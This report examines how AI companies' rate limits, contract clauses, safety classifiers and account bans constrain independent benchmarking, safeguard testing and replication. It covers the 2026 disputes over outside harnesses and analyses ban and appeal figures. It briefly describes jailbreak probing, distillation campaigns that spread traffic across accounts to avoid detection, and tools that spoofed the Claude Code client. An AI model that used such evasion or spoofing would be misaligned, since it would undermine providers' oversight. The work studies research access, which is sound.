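# How AI companies' limits on automated use affect independent safety research and the replication of published results

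## What outside testers need from an AI model, and why they automate

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, keep those models on their own servers and sell access over the internet. They publish test results with each new model, such as how much programming work it can finish, how well it answers science questions and how reliably it refuses to help with a weapon. Independent researchers try to check these results and to measure things the company left out. They use programs that send a model thousands of requests, because the tests are too long to type in by hand. But the companies limit automated use. They cap the number of requests an account can make, forbid certain outside software, screen requests for dangerous subjects and close accounts that look abusive. These limits stop some real abuse, but they also stop some research, and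 people disagree about how much research is affected.

The industry accepts, at least in principle, that outsiders should check its work. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading developers, writes that third-party assessments can help confirm safety claims, add methodological independence and supplement a company's own expertise. It is referring to assessments that the companies help to arrange. But most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products, according to Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier AI Auditing*. The terms a company offers its ordinary customers therefore largely determine what an outsider can find out.

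### How outsiders reach a closed model

The simplest way to use a model is through the chat app, where a person types and the model answers. The app works for spot checks, but it has no proper interface for programs, and the company decides which instructions, tools and filters are used with the model.

For a flat monthly fee, a subscription coding tool such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex lets the model read files, run commands and keep working by itself until the job is done. Such software, which gives a model tools and tasks and feeds its output back to it, is called a harness, or scaffold. Researchers can script these tools, but they are still using the company's harness. The contract determines whether they may also use the subscription with a harness the company didn't make.

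Large-scale testing mostly runs through the API, the paid interface through which programs send requests to a model. The researcher picks the model version, attaches any harness and pays by the token, a fragment of a word. Rate limits are the obstacle, since they cap the requests or tokens one account can use per minute, day or week. Under Anthropic's *Rate limits*, the lowest standard tier allows 4,000 requests and 500,000 input tokens a minute on the Claude Fable 5 models, and $500 of use a month. The highest allows $200,000 a month. New customers may start below all the standard tiers. OpenAI's *Rate limits* describes a similar system, in which buying $5 of credit brings a monthly allowance of $500 and buying $500 brings $200,000, though OpenAI warns that reaching a tier does not give access to every model.

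Cloud companies resell the same models, but buying through them does not necessarily loosen the limits. A new subscriber to Claude Platform on AWS, Amazon's cloud service, starts at the lowest tier, and Anthropic still manages the limits, according to AWS's *Rate limits and quotas*. Cloud companies can help pay for testing, though. *TerminalWorld* (2026), a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) for work at a computer's command line, used AWS credits for part of its model testing.

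Whatever the route, the tester gets a configuration, which is a model together with its safeguards, settings and harness. Several configurations can share the same weights, the numbers that training produces. One may include a safety classifier, a separate model that reads requests or outputs and flags those in restricted areas. Another may add a fallback, which hands a flagged request to a weaker model instead of the one the user chose. Testers also can't tell from a model's name exactly what they are testing. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports that some providers swap the weights behind an unchanged address without notice, and that the reseller OpenRouter could by default serve differently compressed copies of a model under one name.

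### Three kinds of outside work

Outside work on a closed model falls into three kinds, and they need different things from the company.

| | Re-running a published benchmark | Measuring a capability the company did not report | Probing whether safeguards hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | Hundreds of runs, fixed in advance | Often several times more, because prompts need tuning first | Anything from a handful of prompts to thousands of variations |
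| Model version | The exact version and settings the company tested | Any version that stays put for the length of the study | The version and safeguards the public now gets |
| Harness | The company's own, or a close equivalent | The researcher's choice | The public product, plus a program to drive it |
| Alarming prompts | Only if the benchmark covers a field such as security or biology | Common in dangerous fields | Always |

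Replication means that an outside party repeats a published test under the stated conditions and compares the result. Of these, it requires the closest match in conditions, which is hard to achieve. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, tells evaluators to record the model version, the provider, the code and every relevant setting, and to document whether safeguards were on. It notes that answers still vary, partly because of how a provider batches requests. The test itself can also change. Version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench (2026), another command-line benchmark, fixed 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0, nine of them because something they relied on online had changed.

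The choice of harness also affects a model's score, though less than raw scores suggest. *TerminalWorld* tested Claude Opus 4.7 in four harnesses, and it solved between 45.0% and 62.5% of tasks. Much of that spread came from the test software failing before the model had started. Without those failures the range was 57.3% to 64.8%, which is still wide enough that a faithful replication using a different harness could appear to refute the original result.

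Measuring an unreported capability gives the researcher more freedom but takes more requests. A poor prompt can make a capable model look weak, so the International Network advises evaluators, as a rule of thumb, to try out prompts and settings on 70 to 80% of the test items and keep the rest untouched for the final score. This tuning takes requests whose results are not included in the published score. Outsiders still have plenty to measure. Kapoor and colleagues found that only two of their nine benchmarks had ever been run on four or more of the models on their list in the same harness.

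Testers probe a model's safeguards by asking for what the company forbids and seeing whether the model supplies it. Shayne Longpre and colleagues, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2024, credit independent testers with finding weaknesses that appear when models are used in languages with little training text. They also credit them with finding a wide range of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own rules. Sending such prompts can breach a company's usage policy, which sets out what customers may do with its models, and so also breach the wider contract, the terms of service.

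To measure a model's capabilities in a dangerous field, such as how much it understands about pathogens, testers need its safety filters off. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that guardrails on the commercial product can hide a model's full capabilities, since a low score may reflect either ignorance or refusal. Testers who want to know whether the filters work need them on, in the same configuration the public uses. SecureBio, which assesses models for biological risk before release, tests snapshots as close to the deployed configuration as it can get. Ordinary customers have only the version with filters on, so they can study the filters more easily than the underlying model.

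### Why a person cannot do it by hand

In a Terminal-Bench task, the harness gives the model a job on an isolated virtual computer, such as optimising a database query. The model replies with a command, the harness runs it and sends back the output, and this repeats until the model stops or time runs out. Snorkel AI notes that each task in version 2.0 has a time limit. A script then checks the state of the machine. The official Terminal-Bench command for version 2.1 runs each task five times, and the instructions for the later version 4.1.0 also specify five attempts. Running 89 tasks five times each takes 445 runs.

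Each run takes many calls to the model. *TerminalWorld*, which used similar tasks in the same testing framework, reports an average of 10.6 to 41.5 turns per task, depending on the model and harness. At that rate, 445 runs would take about 4,700 to 18,500 calls. Someone pasting commands back and forth at one a minute would need two to eight working weeks and would probably exceed the time limits, so it would no longer be the same test.

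The five attempts at each task are useful because a model may solve a task once and fail it the next time. The Terminal-Bench leaderboard gives margins of 1.1 to 1.7 percentage points around its averages. If those margins reflect random variation between runs, making only one attempt per task would widen them by a factor of the square root of five, to between 2.5 and 3.8 points, which is too wide to settle many disputes over a published score.

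Testers could drop some of the tasks instead. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, tried this with eight benchmarks, keeping only tasks that between 30 and 70% of past attempts had solved. That removed 44 to 70% of the tasks and left the ranking of agents largely intact. But the reduced task sets accounted for at most 90% of the variation in full scores, and that fell to 65% when the harness was new to the method. A shortened test can show which of two models is ahead, but it is a poor way to check whether a company's figure is right.

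Standard API rate limits leave room for a full test of 445 runs. Based on *TerminalWorld*'s averages, the test would use 77 to 309 million tokens. At Anthropic's entry rate for the Fable models, that would take roughly two and a half to ten and a half hours, or less because Anthropic does not count text it has already cached. The monthly spending cap is more restrictive. The Terminal-Bench leaderboard lists a dollar figure for each of 17 entries, apparently the cost of the run, from $134 to $2,059. Four of these exceed the $500 that Anthropic's lowest standard tier allows in a month. Anthropic says customers can request higher limits once they use half of their current ones, but it has to approve the request.

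Charnock and colleagues warn that rate limits may keep outside testers from getting statistically significant results. This is more plausible for a new account, or for a study as large as the one by Kapoor and colleagues, who made 21,730 agent runs for about $40,000. It seems too pessimistic for one benchmark run on an established account.

### Why the traffic looks like abuse

A benchmark run can look like an attack to the company running the model. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of illicit distillation. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) lists the signs: massive volume in a few areas, highly repetitive prompts, and content of the kind most valuable for training a model.

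Benchmark runs are repetitive and narrow by design, and Terminal-Bench measures coding with tools, the same capability Moonshot and MiniMax sought. Anthropic noticed DeepSeek using Claude to grade answers against a rubric; the International Network likewise recommends AI graders with detailed rubrics when no program can check an answer. Anthropic has also built detectors for prompts that draw out a model's step-by-step reasoning. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to see that reasoning because it helps them tell whether a model is refusing a task or can't do it.

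According to Anthropic, DeepSeek spread synchronised traffic over several accounts, apparently to raise its throughput and avoid detection. A university group whose members all ran the same test from their own accounts in the week before a deadline would produce a similar pattern on a smaller scale. Safeguard tests also involve harmful subject matter, and a company can't tell from the text of a request for a nerve agent recipe whether it came from a tester.

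The number of requests distinguishes distillation from research only in the clearest cases. DeepSeek's campaign, the smallest of the three, ran to more than 150,000 exchanges, about eight times the upper estimate for a Terminal-Bench run. But the 21,730 runs by Kapoor and colleagues, at only ten calls each, would come to more than 200,000, though spread over nine models from four companies. Anthropic also had evidence beyond the prompts, including network addresses and shared payment methods, which can clear a researcher as well as expose a distiller if somebody reviews it. A filter that checks only the prompts has much less evidence and will inevitably produce some false positives, legitimate users or requests that it wrongly flags as abusive. Anthropic has meanwhile tightened its checks on educational accounts and security research programs, which honest academics would use but which it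 counts among the routes that fraudsters exploit most.

### What the restrictions are for

Companies may restrict automated use to prevent misuse, to protect capacity and price, or to hinder competitors, and they often give several reasons at once. Anthropic says its rate limits exist to "mitigate misuse and manage capacity". OpenAI cites abuse, fair access and the load on its servers, but its example of abuse is a flood of requests meant to overload the service, which is a capacity problem. Rate limits do not stop someone from requesting malware at a slow pace.

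A program that runs day and night can use far more computing than a flat monthly subscription covers, which gives a company reason to push automation towards the metered API. Companies also want to stop competitors from copying their models. Anthropic describes distillation as a way for rivals to acquire capabilities in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost, but it presents illicit distillation chiefly as a danger to national security, since copied models are unlikely to keep their safeguards. Blocking an account serves both the commercial purpose and the security one.

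A company's reason for limiting automated use determines what might persuade it to make room for research. If the problem is capacity, paying more or waiting longer can solve it. If the company is worried about misuse, it needs to know who is asking, which suggests vetted access, meaning wider permissions only for people or organisations it has approved. In a post for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Longpre and colleagues propose broader protection for good-faith research through two promises. Under a legal safe harbor, the company would not sue researchers, and under a technical safe harbor, it would not suspend or block their accounts. A company worried about rivals might also want assurance that nobody will train a competing model on the results.

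Judging each restriction therefore requires knowing its aim and the kind of outside work it blocks. A $500 monthly cap protects capacity and limits fraud, but it most restricts re-runs and capability studies, because they need many requests. A safety classifier is meant to prevent misuse. It may never affect an ordinary coding benchmark, but it can stop a safeguard test at the first prompt or lower a model's biology score without the tester noticing.

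## What the written rules say about automation

An AI company usually writes one contract for people who use its app or a monthly subscription, and another for customers who pay for the API. A usage policy applies to both groups. A researcher who uses a script to send prompts through the app will usually breach the app contract, but can send the same prompts through the API without breaching the API contract, unless the aim is to get past a safeguard or train a rival model.

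OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) took effect on January 1, 2026 and cover ChatGPT and the company's other services for individuals. API customers accept a separate Services Agreement, whose current edition took effect the same day, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which records changes in companies' terms. In the May 2025 edition of that agreement, OpenAI lists nine things customers may not do. The version for US government buyers, dated April 30, 2026, has the same list.

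Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), dated October 8, 2025, govern the Claude app and individual subscriptions, while Commercial Terms govern the API. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since November 12, 2026, applies to everyone who sends the models a prompt, including researchers who buy Claude through a cloud company.

Google splits its rules among more documents. Its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, dated March 23, 2026 according to ConductAtlas, supplement the general terms for all Google APIs (Google, 2021). Its coding platform, Antigravity, has its own terms, and so do products still in preview.

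| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated access outside the API | Individuals may not "automatically or programmatically extract data or Output" | No access "through automated or non-human means" without an API key or explicit permission | No outside software on an Antigravity login |
| Evading rate limits | Customers may not "circumvent any rate limits" | Consumer terms have only a general ban on bypassing "systems or protective measures" | API users may not circumvent limits; going beyond them takes Google's consent |
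| Bypassing safeguards | Bans bypassing "protective measures or safety mitigations" | Same general ban | Bans bypassing protective measures |
| Reverse engineering | Bans it, including "model extraction or stealing attacks" | API customers may not "reverse engineer or duplicate the Services" | Users may not "reverse engineer, extract or replicate any component" |
| Competing models | Bans using output to develop them, with a narrow exception | Bans using the service "to build a competing product or service" | Bans using the service "to develop models that compete" |
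| Publishing benchmark results | Customers own the output, but need permission for public statements about the relationship | Consumer terms give users the output, and the list of banned uses does not mention publication | For some preview products, no disclosing output to a third party |
| Exception for research | None attached to these clauses | None attached to these clauses, though Anthropic can give permission | None attached to these clauses, though Google can give permission |

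Mistral, the French developer, has a similar rule against reverse engineering. ConductAtlas quotes the rule as barring customers from trying to discover the "algorithms, weights, or systems" behind Mistral's products.

The ban on scripts matters most to people who want to test the apps. Someone studying how ChatGPT responds to distressed users over thousands of conversations would have to type every prompt by hand or break the contract. Sending the prompts through the API avoids the breach but tests a different configuration from the app's. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* contain the same ban.

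OpenAI's consumer and business contracts both forbid bypassing its safety mitigations, which rules out jailbreaks, so a tester can't avoid the rule by paying for a business account. Taken literally, the clause applies to researchers checking whether a filter works as well as to criminals trying to get past it. Of the three kinds of outside work, the contracts most plainly forbid probing safeguards, while they allow ordinary benchmark runs.

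OpenAI's API customers also may not "configure the Services to avoid Usage Limits" or transfer API keys to one another. A university lab that used the common workaround of splitting one large test among its members' accounts to finish sooner would probably breach the first rule, even if each member stayed under the individual cap.

OpenAI restricts reverse engineering, which it defines to include any attempt to discover the "underlying components" of its services. That could plausibly cover a study that infers a model's size from its answers. It might also cover checking whether a provider has replaced a model's weights without announcing it or changing the model's name, which researchers need to know to replicate a result carefully. OpenAI makes an exception only where the restriction would conflict with the law.

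### Competing models and published results

All three companies forbid customers from using their models to build competitors. These clauses are clearly aimed at distillation, but their wording is broader. Anthropic, for example, forbids using its services to build any "competing product or service", and lists training a model as only one example. In August 2025 it cut off OpenAI's API access under its competitive restrictions. VentureBeat, citing Wired's sources, reports that OpenAI had been using Claude to benchmark its own models and to test safety responses. OpenAI's staff had also been using Anthropic's coding tools, so it isn't clear that Anthropic would have cut off access over benchmarking alone. The clause is a greater risk for safety researchers at rival labs than for academics with no product to sell.

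Academics can still run into the clause when they train a model. Suppose a group uses GPT's answers to train a small classifier that recognises dangerous requests, and posts it online for others to use. OpenAI's exception allows customers to train classifiers on its models' output, but only if they do not distribute them or make them commercially available to third parties. Publishing the classifier is normal research practice, but the group would lose the exception by doing it. OpenAI could then argue that the classifier competes with its own moderation tool.

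The rules on publication are looser. OpenAI's Services Agreement has no clause on benchmark results, although it incorporates a separate sharing and publication policy. It forbids either side from making "any public statement about its relationship" with the other without written permission. Companies write such clauses to control marketing, but a strict reader might apply this one to a paper's acknowledgment of extra access from OpenAI.

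Google has a stricter rule for some products. Under its *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products*, customers may use a preview product only for evaluation and testing, and may not disclose its output to a third party. A tester could therefore run a benchmark and perhaps publish the score, but not the model's answers, which others would need to check the score. In April 2026 Google exempted Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, among others, when customers used them through its enterprise API, but the restriction remains for other preview products.

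No company included a research exception in any of these clauses, but some customers get different terms. OpenAI's standard agreement of May 2025 allowed it to suspend a customer for violating the terms. The US government version removes that ground from the suspension clause, leaving only legal requirements and security emergencies, and an addendum makes any suspension for a violation subject to the government's dispute procedure. The government had the bargaining power to get these changes, unlike a graduate student, who accepts the standard terms with a click.

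### The 2026 dispute over outside harnesses

On January 9, 2026, Anthropic began to reject subscription logins from software it had not made. Tools such as OpenCode, an open-source coding harness, had been identifying themselves to Anthropic's servers as Claude Code, which let users run Claude in the harness they preferred while still paying a flat monthly fee. *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown*, a developer's 2026 chronology, records that Anthropic gave no warning and that users learned of the change from an error message. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, then said on X that Anthropic had tightened its safeguards "against spoofing the Claude Code harness", and admitted that abuse filters had wrongly banned some accounts.

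In mid-February Anthropic stated in writing that login tokens from its Free, Pro and Max plans would work only in Claude Code and on Claude.ai, and that everything else would need an API key. The consumer terms of October 2025 already prohibited automated access without an API key unless Anthropic explicitly permitted it, so the chronology's author is only partly right to complain that Anthropic enforced the rule six weeks before publishing it. The February wording made clear that outside harnesses did not have that permission. Anthropic called it a clarification and said it would not cancel accounts, according to The AI Report's *Anthropic Clarifies Terms for Third-Party AI Agents, Impacting OpenClaw Users*. In March the company sent legal demands to OpenCode, which removed its Claude login.

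On April 4 Anthropic announced that Pro and Max subscriptions no longer covered outside tools, and moved that use to separate billing. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said that "subscriptions weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools". The Chinese technology site ifeng Tech (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that Anthropic also cited an "outsized strain" on its infrastructure. By one estimate, people were then running more than 135,000 copies of OpenClaw, an agent that many left on around the clock.

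Anthropic changed course on May 13, announcing that from June 15 subscribers would receive a monthly credit for scripts and outside tools, worth $20 on the Pro plan and $100 or $200 on the two Max plans. Subscribers would spend the credit at full API prices and lose any unused amount at the end of the month. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* describes a hostile reception, since many subscribers saw the credit Anthropic had presented as a benefit as a new cap. The scheme lasted about two hours on June 15 before Anthropic suspended it and withdrew the credits while it looked for another approach, ifeng Tech reports.

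Anthropic continued to bill by usage for outside tools on a Claude login. In July the developer's blog Invidious Musings (2026) reproduced a warning from one such harness, Pi, that Anthropic would bill its use per token as "extra usage" and not count it against the plan. Credits have since returned in another form, covered in Anthropic's October help page *Monthly API credits for Max and Team plans*. If they work like an ordinary API balance, a researcher can spend them in any harness.

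Google had a similar but shorter dispute. Around February 12 to 14, subscribers who had connected OpenClaw to their Antigravity login found that Google had disabled the service on their accounts. Some were paying $250 a month, and PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that they got no warning email or grace period. Varun Mohan, an engineer at Google DeepMind, blamed "malicious usage" that had degraded the service for other users, and said that capacity was limited. VentureBeat reports that he also conceded that some of the users had not known they were breaking the terms.

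Google restored the accounts at the end of the month but kept the rule. *Google bans users for using Antigravity with OpenClaw* (DeepakNess, 2026) reproduces the company's notice and its advice that people who want an outside coding agent use an API key. The current Antigravity terms name OpenClaw as an example of software that users may not connect. *Gemini CLI Is Apache 2.0 Licensed, but Read the Terms of Service* (Shigeoka, 2026) points out that Google's command-line tool, Gemini CLI, has a similar restriction even though its code is open source. Researchers may read and modify the tool's code, but they may not use other software to directly access the service behind it.

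OpenAI, by contrast, let Codex subscribers use their plans inside OpenCode, OpenHands and RooCode in early 2026. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, provide for "Sign in with ChatGPT", which lets users connect their accounts, including certain features, to outside tools. The consumer terms still forbid extracting output programmatically. OpenAI states that the service terms prevail in a conflict, but they do not say whether a connected tool may save thousands of benchmark answers for scoring. This access may not last. Axios expects every provider to move away from unlimited use eventually, because they all face the same costs.

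### Were the reasons technical or commercial?

Anthropic first gave technical reasons for its January block. According to Shihipar, unauthorised harnesses caused bugs and unusual patterns of use that the company could not properly diagnose, and users blamed the model. Anthropic collects telemetry, meaning automatic reports on how its software is running, from Claude Code but not from other people's tools. By April, the reason it gave was mainly the load on its systems.

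Critics thought the real reason was price. Users on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, compared the subscription to an all-you-can-eat buffet where Anthropic controlled how fast people could eat. An outside harness removed that control. The chronology's author estimates that a subscriber paying $200 a month could use $1,000 to $5,800 worth of computing at API prices by leaving agents running in a loop.

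Anthropic's later conduct fits the critics' account better than the technical one. The company never blocked API keys in the same tools. A harness that sends no telemetry sends none however the user pays, so missing telemetry can't explain why Anthropic accepted OpenCode at one price and refused it at another. Capacity is a more convincing reason, but it is hard to separate from price, because charging by the token rations scarce computing. Google's advice to switch to an API key follows the same logic.

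For most researchers, the dispute was about money. They were still allowed to test Claude or Gemini through the API in any harness. Subscriptions had been a cheaper way to do this, but Anthropic's terms had not clearly allowed it.

The exception is research on the subscription products themselves. A tester may want to know whether a Claude Code subscriber gets the same quality as an API customer, or how often the Antigravity agent deletes files it should have left alone. Paying for API access does not answer these questions, because the subscription product itself has to be tested. Anthropic at least offers a scripted mode, in which Claude Code takes one instruction, prints the result and exits. Google's position is less clear. In August 2026 a developer asked on the company's forum, in *Is invoking the official Antigravity CLI (agy --print)*, whether an extension could start Google's unmodified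 command-line tool using a documented option made for scripts. The extension would not touch the login or bypass any quota. The terms forbid reaching the service with "third party software", which might include any program that starts Google's tool, such as this extension or a benchmark harness.

### Hours and dollars for a full test

How much the API's limits slow a test depends on the test's size and how the company counts tokens. If each of the 445 runs in a full Terminal-Bench test uses a million tokens, which is more than *TerminalWorld*'s averages imply, the test uses 445 million. At 2 million tokens a minute, that takes about 3.7 hours. At 50,000 a minute, it takes about 148 hours, or just over six days. Anthropic's lowest standard tier for the Fable 5 models allows 500,000 input tokens a minute, so the test takes 14.8 hours if all the tokens are input.

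Caching shortens this a great deal because Anthropic's limit exempts cached text. An agent sends the whole conversation back to the model at every turn, so most of the input is repeated. If each of *n* turns adds the same amount of text, the model processes 1 + 2 + … + *n* = *n*(*n* + 1)/2 portions, of which only *n* are new. The new share is therefore 2/(*n* + 1), or between 17% and 5% for *TerminalWorld*'s averages of 10.6 to 41.5 turns. In the best case, only this share counts toward the limit.

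| Input tokens allowed per minute | Nothing cached | All repeats cached, 10.6 turns | All repeats cached, 41.5 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 (a restricted account) | 148 hours | 26 hours | 7 hours |
| 500,000 (Anthropic's lowest standard tier) | 14.8 hours | 2.6 hours | 42 minutes |
| 2,000,000 (a generous allowance) | 3.7 hours | 38 minutes | 10 minutes |

Real tests will fall between the columns, because caches expire and turns vary in length. The limit on requests hardly matters, because even in the 42-minute case the harness would make about 440 calls a minute, and Anthropic allows 4,000. On a standard account, the rate limit would delay a tester by a day at most.

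Cost is a bigger obstacle. By the estimate in the developer's chronology, $200 bought about 13.3 million tokens of Claude Opus 4.7 in spring 2026, or roughly $15 per million. At that rate, 445 million tokens would cost about $6,700. This overestimates the cost of an agent test, because the rate seems to average input and output prices, and agents mostly consume input, much of it cached. If cached text costs a tenth as much as new text, and the discount applies to nearly all the tokens, the cost falls to between $950 and $1,700, which is within the range of $134 to $2,059 on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard. A more expensive model would raise the estimates in proportion.

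These figures also allow a rough estimate of what it costs to lose the subscription route. If a $200 plan yielded $1,000 or more of computing in a month, a subscriber could have run many of the leaderboard's tests on one month's fee. Paying by the token adds nothing to the cost of the cheapest test and about $1,900 to that of the most expensive. A funded group can absorb that, but a student may not be able to. Anthropic's short-lived credit scheme would not have helped much, because its largest monthly credit, $200, would have paid for 13 of the 445 runs at the undiscounted rate. OpenAI's subscribers can still use an outside harness at the flat price, which makes its models cheaper to test this way, provided OpenAI does not treat a benchmark as forbidden extraction.

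### Clauses that companies rarely or suddenly enforce

These contracts give the companies broad powers to act against customers. Anthropic may throttle, suspend or terminate an account when it merely suspects a violation of its usage policy. OpenAI's consumer terms require it to determine that a breach has occurred, but they also preserve its right to enforce a rule it has previously left unenforced.

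The 2026 dispute suggests that the text of a rule is not a reliable guide to its enforcement. Anthropic's ban on automated access had been in its consumer terms for three months before the company began to reject outside tools in January. People used the tools openly during that time, and the tools' developers could reasonably have thought that Anthropic didn't mind. Jailbreak research may be in a similar position now. The clauses against it are broad, but finding out how many researchers have lost access because of them would require records of bans and appeals.

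## Account bans and appeals: figures and case reports

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months. Users filed 398,000 appeals in the same period, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans. These counts come from Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), a page the company updates about twice a year. The earlier figures below come from the January 2026 edition, from Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and from the page's predecessor, Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025).

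| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals as a share of bans | Share of appeals that succeeded | Overturned bans as a share of all bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
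| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

The percentages are approximate, because Anthropic rounds its counts and because an appeal it settles in January may concern a ban from December. Even so, appeals clearly succeeded more often in 2026 than before. Anthropic's detection may have become less accurate, or its reviewers more generous. Reversing a single batch of mistaken automated bans would also produce these figures. Anthropic's wider description of what leads to a ban can't explain the eightfold rise, because it already applied to the count for late 2025, before the rise. The description had covered breaches of the usage policy, and Anthropic widened it to cover breaches of its terms and its rules on supported regions.

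OpenAI's figures are hard to compare with these. The headline counts in OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* cover other matters, such as 126,597 child-safety reports and several hundred government requests for user data in the first half of 2026. Under the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on how online services moderate content, OpenAI also has to describe its moderation actions, the complaints it receives and its use of automated tools. Anthropic reports under the same law, but its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only certain features of the Claude.ai app, not the API. The European data may improve. According to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026), the European Commission placed ChatGPT under the law's strictest rules in August 2026, and OpenAI must comply by January 2027.

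The same law allows a rough comparison with social media. A blogger calculated in *DSA appeals* that very large platforms reversed 39.1% of decided complaints, compared with Anthropic's 10.6%. The difference doesn't show that Anthropic's bans are more accurate, because platforms such as TikTok handle disputes about individual posts and videos, and their users may complain more readily, or with better reason, than people who have lost a whole account.

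### Why the ratios are not error rates

Anthropic's counts are not enough to calculate a false-positive rate for researchers, which is the share of legitimate research accounts that Anthropic wrongly bans. The counts do not include the number of legitimate research accounts or how many of them Anthropic banned by mistake, and they do not record banned users' occupations.

Anthropic overturned 0.37% of its bans, but that figure is a poor guide to how real users fared, because many banned accounts probably have no real customer behind them who would appeal. Anthropic has described a proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts to resell access to Claude against the company's rules, and that replaced accounts when they were banned. If, for illustration, 90% of the accounts banned in early 2026 were of this kind and nobody appealed for them, the other 1.14 million would account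 for every appeal. Of those real users, about 35% would have appealed and 3.7% would have got their accounts back, ten times the published ratio.

The number of reversals also leaves out some mistaken bans. A student who loses a cheap subscription may find it easier to switch to another company than to fill in a form, and a ban stands if nobody answers the appeal. If uncontested bans were wrong as often as Anthropic found contested bans to be, the company would have banned about 1.2 million accounts by mistake in six months, rather than 42,000. This estimate is probably too high, since people with a good case have more reason to appeal, but the published counts can't narrow the range much.

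A low error rate can still produce a large share of wrongful bans. A hypothetical company has 10 million accounts, 1% of them abusive, and bans every account its detector flags. If the detector catches 90% of the abusive accounts and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest, about 35% of the bans are wrongful.

- Abusive accounts banned: 100,000 × 0.90 = 90,000
- Legitimate accounts banned: 9,900,000 × 0.005 = 49,500
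- Share of bans that are wrong: 49,500 ÷ 139,500 ≈ 35%

Legitimate users outnumber abusers 99 to one, so even though the company wrongly bans only 0.5% of legitimate users, more than a third of its bans are mistakes.

The average also doesn't show how much higher the risk is for a small group whose traffic looks abusive. Suppose 10,000 of the legitimate accounts belong to safety researchers who send jailbreak prompts, and the detector wrongly flags 20% of them. The company then bans 2,000 researchers. The group's risk of a wrongful ban is forty times the average, but it accounts for only 4% of wrongful bans, so ending those bans would barely change the company's overall error rate.

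Both OpenAI and Anthropic use automated systems to look for violations. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists alongside human review, while Anthropic uses versions of Claude that each monitor for one type of harm. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports error rates for one such system at Anthropic, in which Claude assesses the safety of each conversation just after replying. On Claude Fable 5, the system flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

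That 1% rate is per conversation, and a flag doesn't necessarily lead to a ban, because Claude also gives each conversation a priority score for human review. But false flags accumulate faster for people who automate their work. Someone who has ten harmless conversations a week would get a false flag about every ten weeks. If each run counts as a conversation with an independent 1% chance of a flag, a tester who does a full Terminal-Bench test of 445 runs in one day would get four or five, and would have only about a 1% chance of getting none. Ordinary coding tasks probably get fewer flags than this, and safeguard tests probably get many more. A company that judges accounts by their number of flags, without adjusting for how much they send, will therefore tend to ban heavy users, including evaluators.

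### Bans that companies reversed or called mistakes

The case closest to replication dates from August 2026 and is known only second-hand. Daily News' *Discussion Sparked Over Alleged Anthropic Account Ban for Using Evaluation Harness* summarises a complaint, passed on by a Twitter user from someone else, that Anthropic had banned an account for using an evaluation harness with another company's model. A follow-up, Daily News' *Anthropic Clarifies API Ban Policy Regarding LLM Evaluation Harnesses*, reports that an Anthropic representative denied that the company bans people for this. The representative blamed a false positive from an automated account classifier, and Anthropic offered the user a job opportunity.

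Neither summary names the user or the representative, or mentions whether Anthropic restored the account. It is also unclear whether the harness was Anthropic's own or a general one. The representative was describing Anthropic's policy, but the ban came from a classifier error, and another evaluator could be banned the same way. The policy therefore doesn't support the Daily News conclusion that developers can benchmark Claude against its competitors without being banned.

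On October 23, 2026, a security researcher known as log4j reported that OpenAI had banned their account, which held about $500, for "cyber abuse". Two days earlier, log4j had posted about reverse-engineering a 2025 Samsung television, which means working out how its software operates without the original source code. They had used OpenAI's Codex for the work. By log4j's account, the work stayed on their own device and never involved finding vulnerabilities or writing attacks, but only OpenAI could check that against its logs. *禁令解封！*, an article on the Chinese technology site ifeng Tech (凤凰网, 2026), reproduces an email in which OpenAI apologised for having "incorrectly deactivated" the account. The email did not mention reverse engineering or any change in policy. OpenAI restored access after 11 days.

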